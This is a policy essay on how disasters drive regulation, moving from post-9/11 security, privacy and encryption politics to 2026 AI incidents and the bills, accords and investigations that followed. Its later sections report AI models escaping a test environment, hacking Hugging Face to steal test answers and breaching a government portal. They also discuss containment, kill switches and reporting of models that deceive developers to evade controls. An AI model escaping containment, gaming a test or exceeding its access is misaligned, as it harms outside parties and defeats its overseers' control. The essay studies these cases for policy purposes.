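American regulators usually consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. The doors cost less than that, and the marshals cost 18 times the upper limit. The marshals would cost $10 million per life saved only if 18 times as many lives were at risk, or 5,400 a year, which is equivalent to almost two attacks the size of September 11 every year.

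The risk reductions are judgements, since nobody can measure hijackings that did not happen. The ranking is very likely right, because a new door protects every flight an airliner makes, while marshals can travel on only a small share of flights. But hijackers cannot know which flights have marshals on board, so the programme may deter some people who never appear in any record. The calculation also counts only lives, not damaged buildings or lost business. In later work that dealt with some of these problems, Stewart and Mueller found that a very risk-averse official might come close to even odds on keeping the marshals, though few government agencies are that cautious about anything else. They later lowered their estimate of the marshals' effect, which the Mershon Center, a research institute at Ohio State University, reports as a 0.2 per cent reduction in risk for more than $1 billion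 a year.

The reinforced cockpit doors installed after the attacks also created an unintended risk. In March 2015, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. The door kept the captain from getting back in.

Stewart and Mueller also favored a second barrier to protect the cockpit while a pilot steps out, which they considered cheaper and more effective than marshals. Congress did not require one on new airliners until 2018. The most immediate fix, passenger resistance, needed no law. Passengers on the fourth plane fought back that same morning after learning by phone what had happened to the other planes, and later hijackers could not count on passengers to comply.

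### Deaths on the roads

Many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, and driving is much more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,600 additional road deaths over the following year, more than six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes. *How Terrorism Paranoia Killed 1,600 Americans in 2002*, by Jane Bosveld, popularised the figure.

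In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated that there were 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, after controlling for weather, road conditions and existing trends. Another version of the abstract gives 344 a month and a total of about 2,170.

The number is uncertain because the effect is small compared with ordinary road deaths, which ran at about 3,500 a month. An extra 327 is roughly 9 per cent of that, and the researchers had to separate it from other causes of monthly variation. A study of the first 20 days found no appreciable change in the death rate, although less severe injuries increased. Researchers also disagreed about where the extra deaths happened. An earlier analysis found an increase only in the Northeast, close to New York, while a later one that Gigerenzer co-wrote found substantial increases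 in the Midwest as well.

Most of these estimates measure the effect of fear, which no legislator chose, but the new security procedures also gave people a reason to drive. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a passage citing an estimate that delays and added costs at airports lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, mainly because people stop taking short flights. If that is anywhere near right, the delays killed more people each year than the 300 whom Stewart and Mueller's figures put at risk from hijackers, so even perfect airport security would have caused more deaths than it prevented. The 500 depends on how many travellers switched and for how long, so it may well be too high for later years. Still, each death looked like an ordinary car crash, so these deaths had as little political weight as those of patients who never got a drug that the 1962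 law had delayed.

### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. Two of the letters were addressed to Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, and some congressional offices were closed when Congress passed the PATRIOT Act.

Under the existing rules, a laboratory had to register with the government to ship or receive certain dangerous pathogens, but not to keep them. The PATRIOT Act made it a crime to hold such material without a peaceful purpose and barred some people, including convicted felons, from handling the listed pathogens. A second law, which Bush signed in June 2002, made laboratories register any listed pathogens they held and required background checks on everyone with access.

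These rules were designed to keep dangerous outsiders away from pathogens. Many people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq of the anthrax attacks. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the killer already had clearance and no criminal record for a check to find. Rules requiring laboratories to keep assessing staff who work with the most dangerous agents took effect only in 2013. By then the government had spent heavily on research into defences against biological attack, and many more people were handling dangerous pathogens than in 2001.

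Both laws also mainly regulated who could hold a pathogen and did little to restrict which experiments they could do with it. That left the dispute over gain-of-function research for a later decade.

### Why Congress left encryption alone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted a system called key escrow, which would have let the authorities get copies of people's keys with a court order. The administration gave up the plan after years of opposition from technology companies and civil liberties groups. In January 2000 it loosened the rules on exporting strong encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

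On September 13, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire reopened the question. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *H.R. 2500* (2001), he urged manufacturers to give investigators "the technical capability to get the keys", subject to court oversight. He complained that they had refused, mostly for competitive reasons.

Gregg's office told a caller on September 18 that he had no plans at present for a bill to limit encryption. Yet he spoke in favor of the idea again the next day, according to *Cryptography Policy*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. According to a *New York Times* report of September 25, excerpted by KDnuggets (2001), he was meeting Attorney General John Ashcroft to get encryption limits onto the agenda. On October 16 his spokesman ruled a bill out. Declan McCullagh, the reporter who broke the news, wrote in *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption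 bill* (2001) that the senator had "abruptly changed his mind". It seems more likely that he had sought support for a month and found none. The CCIA (2001), an industry group that had written to him opposing the idea, welcomed the news.

*New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely* (2001), a *San Francisco Chronicle* report reposted by HITB, gives the best contemporary explanation of why new limits were unlikely. The Justice Department had been the main advocate of limits in the 1990s, but it did not mention encryption when it asked Congress for new powers. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that Bush's officials had watched Clinton's struggle with the issue and would not repeat it. As a senator, Ashcroft had sided with opponents of key escrow. No other lawmaker publicly backed Gregg.

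Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the popular email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, thought that a bill "ready to go right after the attack" would have had a better chance. Kingdon would have agreed about the timing. But key escrow was already a familiar idea that needed little drafting. Experts had spent years criticizing it and had warned that criminals might break into a central store of keys and read everyone's messages.

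There was also no evidence that the hijackers had used encryption, Lee Gomes reported in *Encryption Can't Be Limited, Experts Say* (2001). But Gomes's main point was that it was too late to limit the technology, because every recent web browser in the United States contained strong encryption and online shopping relied on it. Dan Boneh, a computer scientist at Stanford, said he could write a simple encryption system in under an hour using only spreadsheet functions.

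Encryption had spread too far for Congress to achieve Gregg's aim of reading terrorists' messages. A careful terrorist could have used a foreign program or an old copy of an American one, whatever Congress did. But Congress may still have been able to regulate encryption in ordinary products. Gomes reported that a back door for investigators was technically possible, although adding one would have meant recalling most internet software. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. Congress could have placed a similar duty on large software companies, and many less careful criminals would have gone on using their products.

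Congress lacked the will to limit encryption in large part because its use had spread. By 2001 banks, shops and their customers all depended on it, and a limit would have hurt them while doing little to stop al-Qaeda. If Gregg had made the same speech after an attack in 1991, before the public had web browsers, he would have faced fewer opponents and had a better chance of succeeding. AI models that anyone can download could put a government in the same position before a disaster happens.

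Once officials could no longer hope to control encryption itself, they sought to punish people who used it to commit crimes. In 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Activists Alarmed by Measure Aimed at Blocking Encryption* reported on a draft Justice Department bill that would have added up to five years in prison for using encryption to commit a federal felony, and up to ten for a repeat offence. Congress never passed it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had meanwhile been secretly working to weaken or get around commercial encryption.

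### Whether the attacks stalled privacy law

In a 1999 poll that Swire cites, 29 per cent of Americans named loss of personal privacy as their first or second concern for the coming century. No other issue, including terrorism, scored above 23 per cent. In 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission recommended a law on online privacy. Many such bills were before Congress in 2001, and Swire thinks one of them had a real chance of passing. After the attacks, Swire writes, "Congress lost interest in regulating information usage in the private sector."

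Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses built on personal data, makes a stronger claim in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* (2021). She argues that Washington left internet companies alone because intelligence agencies wanted the data they were gathering, which the Constitution kept the state from collecting itself. At a forum covered by Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), she said the young companies "became little heroes".

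Reports from the time show that the law was in trouble before September. In April 2001 John Moore wrote in *Congress Takes a More Thoughtful Turn On Privacy Law* that a national law had seemed inevitable a couple of months earlier, but that the new Bush administration disliked regulation and Congress was no longer in a hurry. Swire concedes that even the Clinton administration had not been ready to back a comprehensive law by 2000.

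The FTC then reversed its position. Its new chairman, Timothy Muris, announced on October 4 that he did not support online privacy legislation for the time being. In his *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, he argued that a recent law on financial privacy had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", that companies collected more data offline than online, and that nobody knew what new rules would cost. He acknowledged the attacks but said national security was outside the FTC's purview, and he promised to raise spending on privacy by half. Muris favored free markets and might well have reached the same view without the attacks. eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* (2001) blamed both his speech and the antiterrorism bills for the "suddenly gloomy" prospects of a privacy law.

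The idea survived into 2002. That April, Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the *Online Personal Privacy Act* (2002), with Republicans among its sponsors. It would have made websites get consent before collecting sensitive information such as medical or financial details. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Hollings chaired, approved it 15 to 8, as Datamation's *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate* reported. The technology industry opposed it vigorously, according to Caron Carlson's *IT Opposes Privacy Bill* (2002). By September the bill was stuck behind budget bills, an election and the creation of a homeland security department, according to Sharon Gaudin's *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate* (2002). It never reached a vote of the full Senate. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Hollings lost his chairmanship.

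Swire's version is more convincing than Zuboff's. The attacks took up time and attention that a contested bill needed, and they made collecting personal data look patriotic. But the bill already faced a hostile administration and a well-funded industry, so it might easily have failed anyway. Zuboff shows that intelligence agencies valued the companies' data, but she offers much less evidence that this is why Congress did not regulate them. In IAPP's *How 9/11 changed privacy* (2011), one expert says the growth of technology, rather than the attacks, changed ideas about data privacy, while another blames the attacks for the loss of privacy from government.

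Even on Swire's more modest account, a shock can set back rules for a technology that played no part in it. After an AI-assisted attack by a foreign group, for example, Congress might approve new surveillance powers and drop a pending bill on how companies test their models.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in emergencies and never quite shrinks back, a pattern he compared to a ratchet. In a war or depression, the public wants action and officials take new powers. They give some up when the emergency ends, but the state stays larger than it would otherwise have been, because new agencies defend their budgets, people who benefit defend the agencies, and everyone else gets used to the arrangement.

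Congress tried to guard against this in 2001 by making some of the PATRIOT Act temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists the sections due to expire at the end of 2005, including those on roving wiretaps and on sharing wiretap information. Both chambers later voted to make 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent and to extend the other two, according to the Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

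The two exceptions covered roving wiretaps in intelligence cases and access to business records. The government had used the second to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned from Snowden in 2013. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let both sections lapse in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks. It had acted much faster against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, cutting off its funding in 2003. The project had alarmed both parties while it still had little staff or budget to defend.

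Good rules should last, so a rule's survival does not prove Higgs right about the ratchet. Airliners still have reinforced cockpit doors, for example, and the doors' usefulness is enough to explain that. The air marshal programme is better evidence, because it kept costing around $1 billion a year while estimates of its benefit fell. Airport screening also changed slowly. In December 2001 a man tried and failed to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, and the TSA still made most passengers take off their shoes until July 2025.

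The ratchet is somewhat encouraging for people who hope that a disaster will make AI governable. In New Orleans, concern about flooding faded within a few years of Katrina, but the powers and agencies created after September 11 outlasted the fear that led to them. A good AI law might also last. But in 2001 Congress made most of its choices before it knew what had gone wrong, and the expiry dates it set did little to make it reverse them.

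## What the AI incidents of 2026 have changed so far

In July 2026 the public learned of what appears to be the first cyberattack that AI models planned and carried out by themselves. By December 5, 137 days after OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own, Congress had passed no law in response. By comparison, the PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The cyberattack did lead to letters, bills, voluntary pledges and investigations, but many of these grew out of plans made before July, so it is hard to say how much the cyberattack itself changed.

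### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the intrusion, but the software blogger Willison points out that it did not yet know which model the agent had used.

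On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had described a separate episode in which an unreleased model escaped from a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had been testing how well two models could break into computer systems, and it had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from trying. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on July 9, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The two got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. A week later, OpenAI added that they had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

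OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The advocacy group Public Citizen and some forty other organisations said in an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), that OpenAI took a week to notice it.

The attack injured nobody. No one seriously disputes that AI models carried it out, whereas people still argue about AI's role in that year's strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Yet it took five days to identify the models publicly, and that happened only because OpenAI came forward. By contrast, Swedish scientists in 1986 traced radioactive dust to a Soviet reactor within hours, without Moscow's help.

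Some experts had long said that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked several of them whether the hacking incident was such an event. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge thought the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but noted that it was one of several such alarms for American officials within months. DeLeo and colleagues found that repeated events are the most likely to open a policy window.

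People who agreed on the facts still drew opposite lessons, as Americans do about guns after mass shootings. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for safety tests and incident disclosure to be mandatory. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted fewer restrictions on models. The leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse an attack, because that work looks a lot like preparing one, so the staff turned to a Chinese model that they could run on their own servers. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such limits. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models instead.

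### Two bills with earlier drafts

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, House members introduced two bills on frontier AI. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported both bills alongside the reaction to the attack, which made the bills look like a response to it.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict a system or turn it off, and could fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors then used the attack to promote the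 bill. In their announcement, quoted by CFO Dive, they said the danger of such models "is no longer theoretical". Another of Moran's AI bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated even earlier, June 23.

The second bill concerns audits. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft on AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the draft already included an independent audit requirement. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that two policy developments, rather than an AI accident, explain the draft's timing. The Illinois legislature had just passed a bill with a similar audit rule, and President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI the same week. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan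 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes all six sponsors, but only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, described the incident. She said that an AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such events should not stay behind closed doors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to pay an outside auditor to check each year that they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The Commerce Department could suspend a model's deployment in an emergency, according to Whitford's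 *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026).

Neither bill had become law by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the kill switch bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The sponsors of the audit bill were still working out how far it should override state laws. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws, but no revised text had followed. Bills that do not pass by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress. They may have better prospects there, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be fourth in the Democratic leadership.

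If the president signed the audit bill in January 2027, the largest developers might not have to hire a verifier until the second half of 2028. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier.

In 1962 the Senate held a hearing on thalidomide within weeks of Mintz's article. Congress responded more gently to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. On July 31 the Republican chairman of a cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the incident and asked for a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The letter did not compel him to answer. A day earlier, Branch (2026) had complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands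 Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the attack had not yet led to significant oversight by Congress.

### What the White House asked of the companies

The Trump administration took office opposed to regulating AI, and its change of course also began before the July attack. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the change to an executive order of June 2 and a national security memorandum of June 6. Kahn and Forlini attribute it to Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in April, whose ability to find security flaws alarmed intelligence officials and bank regulators. Like the ozone hole, Mythos was a shock that came from a discovery rather than an accident.

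The June order invited companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licensing system. Within days, the administration acted much more forcefully than the order suggested, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

After July the White House relied mostly on agreements. On August 4 it met the leading companies and settled on a voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, but kept its terms private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, agreeing to independent audits and to protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary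 safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On December 3, the companies accepted the Accord's first deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding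 rules.

The promise on unintended access is the best sign that the July Hugging Face attack influenced the administration. It describes what OpenAI's models did much more closely than the June order, which focused on testing models before release. But other incidents that companies disclosed over the summer may also have influenced the administration.

### Regulators with older powers

In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A company cannot simply ignore a subpoena, as it could an invitation to sign an accord. The FTC had opened its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It was using its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. That authority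 lets the FTC force companies to produce records and punish them for misleading customers, but the agency has no rules for testing dangerous models.

The European Union already has a law that covers frontier models, the AI Act, and it may produce the most forceful response. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Legislators had set that date when the EU adopted the act in 2024, so it was a coincidence that it fell twelve days after OpenAI's admission. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act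 exempts research. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over the internal tests that went wrong.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher action on AI in response, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

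The Medicare breach happened before the public knew of the attack on Hugging Face but came to light two months later, so it could not add to the alarm in July, when members of Congress were introducing their bills. A notification treaty like the one that followed Chernobyl would not solve this problem by itself, because a state can warn other states about an AI model only if the company that runs the model has informed that state.

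| Measure | Under way before July 16? | Link to the incidents | Binding? | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch bill | Yes, drafted by July 13 | Sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack | Only if it passes | In committee |
| Audit bill | Yes, grew out of a June draft | One of six sponsors describes the attack | Only if it passes | Sponsors revising it |
| Request for a briefing | No | Entirely about the attack | No | Sent July 31 |
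| August review arrangement | Partly, the June order invited testing | Terms are not public | No | Agreed |
| White House Accord | Partly, the turn to caution began in June | Promises protection against unintended access | No | First deadlines December 31 |
| FTC subpoenas | Powers yes; inquiry began that summer | Reportedly seek records of safety incidents | Companies must answer | Investigation continuing |
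| EU investigations | Powers yes, under a 2024 law | Agents that left test environments | Yes, with fines | Reported as planned |
| Australian measures | Unclear | Medicare breach | Not yet | Planned |

Only the briefing request clearly resulted entirely from the July attack. For most of the other measures, the attack gave people a better reason to use a proposal or legal power they already had. Kingdon's theory predicts this pattern, which does not mean the attack was unimportant. Kefauver's bill also predated the thalidomide scandal, but it led to a law, and none of the American AI bills had become law by December.

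### Rules that begin at release

The two models attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI during a test. Governments had mostly been preparing to check models when companies release them, so their plans were a poor fit for this incident. In the *Fortune* article *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) calls the use of unreleased systems inside companies an "enormous blind spot". She is a former member of OpenAI's board and now heads a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University.

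OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 Sol at government officials' request and made it widely available only after talks about its safeguards. But those talks concerned the product that customers would use, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards for the test. OpenAI says it never meant to release the other model, so a check at release would not have covered that model.

Several American states already had laws on reporting AI incidents, but these might not have applied either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies only if a model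 deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think a lawyer could argue that the first two conditions were met. The models cheated on a test and bypassed restrictions, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything from OpenAI. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill within a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited damage and fell far short of mass injury. The larger problem is that officials often can't judge whether the conditions are met without the information that a report would have given them. Even when the laws apply, companies need to provide little more than a date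 and a short summary.

The kill switch bill has a similar gap. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", with red-teaming meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Lieu and Moran could argue that this exclusion would not apply to the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, which leaves out the unreleased model. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol too, which earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security could widen these definitions later, but as written the bill would probably not have covered the attack that its sponsors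 used to promote it.

It would also have come too late to stop the attack. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the department. Hugging Face had also ended the intrusion before anyone outside OpenAI could have told officials which model to switch off.

The audit bill fits much better. It would require developers to report a loss of control over a model even if it hurt nobody, and to state whether it happened during internal use. They would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verification organisations would have to examine that use. The bill is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI's admission, but provisions on internal use appear in so many parts of it that the sponsors had probably written most of them earlier. Its weakness is the term "loss of control", which its list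 of definitions does not explain. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies can easily dispute the term, and recommend requiring reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure.

Toner proposes a simpler first step of testing a company's best internal models every few months, using the tests now run before a release. Toner also points to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The Accord is a partial step in this direction because its safety teams and technical controls would operate inside the companies, where the July failure occurred, but each company sets its own minimum standards.

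### Klonick's objection to the kill switch

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks Congress is in danger of learning the wrong lesson. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) notes that OpenAI's apology described the breach as the work of models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of a secure environment. The apology also advertised the models while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the grandest claims of a technology's makers, so that warnings about the technology's danger also promote its power.

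Klonick thinks the evidence points to an ordinary failure, in which a company disabled its own safeguards, contained its models badly and exposed an outsider to harm. Dan Guido, who runs a security firm, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Legislators who believe in an unstoppable machine will naturally want a switch to turn it off, but Klonick says the government already had a crude one, because it had used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market in June. She also warns that a poor rule can be very hard to remove, as with the cookie notices that websites still show long after people stopped finding them useful.

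OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying it gave the test environment no direct connection to the internet. Both explanations could be partly right, because careless containment matters more when a model is good at getting around it, and closer monitoring by OpenAI would have made that skill less important.

The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, security standards for those tests, and liability when outsiders suffer harm. Toner, Arnold and Llerena want many of the same things for nearly opposite reasons, and the audit bill includes the incident reports and audits. Klonick's objection is strongest against the kill switch bill, which would have done little about the July attack. The two views differ mainly over whether well-run companies will be able to contain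 stronger models. If they can, Klonick's ordinary rules should be enough, but if even careful companies can't, a government would have much more use for the power to shut the models down.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and narrow laws

AI was newly prominent in the American elections of November 2026, but few voters heard much about test environments. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These themes are only a rough guide to whether the July attack changed people's minds, but they suggest that politicians expected to win more support by campaigning on harms to recognisable people. Two such harms had already led to binding laws.

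In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a state senator in California, introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Garcia spoke in favor of the bill. In August 2025, while it was still before the legislature, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

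SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. These rules address the deaths quite directly, but they depend on companies detecting a crisis in time and knowing which users are children.

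The law is narrower than its supporters had hoped. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that amendments had removed a ban on design features that encourage excessive use and a requirement to record how often a chatbot brought up suicide first. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a broader bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors. The deaths made it politically difficult to do nothing, but the companies still avoided the rules that would have changed their products most, as drug makers avoided price controls in 1962.

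Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people naked or in sexual acts, followed a similar path. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and several of her classmates. Berry and her mother then campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz for the Take It Down Act. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal rule took effect only in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the events in Aledo.

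The act targets people who publish the images and platforms that leave them up, but not companies whose tools make them. That gap became obvious around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, turn ordinary photographs of women and some children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million of them in eleven days. In Britain, Parliament had already made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent, but the government only brought the offence into force in February 2026, after the outcry over Grok.

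Both laws began with child victims whose families were willing to campaign in public, and neither law required a company to stop building more capable models. The July attack had no such victim. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that suffered most, publicly thanked OpenAI for its help with the investigation and did not ask for regulation.

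## Whether an AI disaster would be recognised and blamed on AI

A disaster with many victims would alarm people more than the break-in at Hugging Face did. But it would lead to limits on AI only if people blamed AI and wanted less of it, rather than better AI. In February 2026, a missile killed about 120 children at a school in Iran during a campaign in which American forces used AI to help choose targets. Nine months later, people still disagreed about whether AI was to blame.

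### Seven criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed seven criteria for predicting which disasters would make governments act. Among other things, the event must be likely, meaning plausible given what people know now, and timely, meaning that governments can still prevent something worse. It must be visceral, so that people notice and feel it, and sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. It must also be unexpected enough that people cannot dismiss it as bad luck.

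The last two criteria are attribution and backlash. Attribution means that people blame progress in AI for the event, rightly or wrongly. Backlash means that they turn against further AI development instead of becoming keener on it. The researchers also name an eighth condition, a policy ready to adopt, but left it out of their assessments because it varies little between kinds of event.

They then judged how several kinds of event would do.

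| Event | In its favor as a warning | What could weaken it | Why people might want more AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Frightening, sudden and unexpected | Investigators may never learn that AI helped | AI could help fight the outbreak and screen orders for genetic material |
| Military planning with AI | Already happening | Much of it is secret, and it spread gradually | Commanders find it useful and fear falling behind rivals |
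| Armed robots used against people | Shocking to watch | Drones became familiar step by step, and people may blame the police or the manufacturer | Machines can die in place of soldiers |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure | Likely, and it cuts off services people need | People already expect more cyberattacks | AI can find and fix security flaws |

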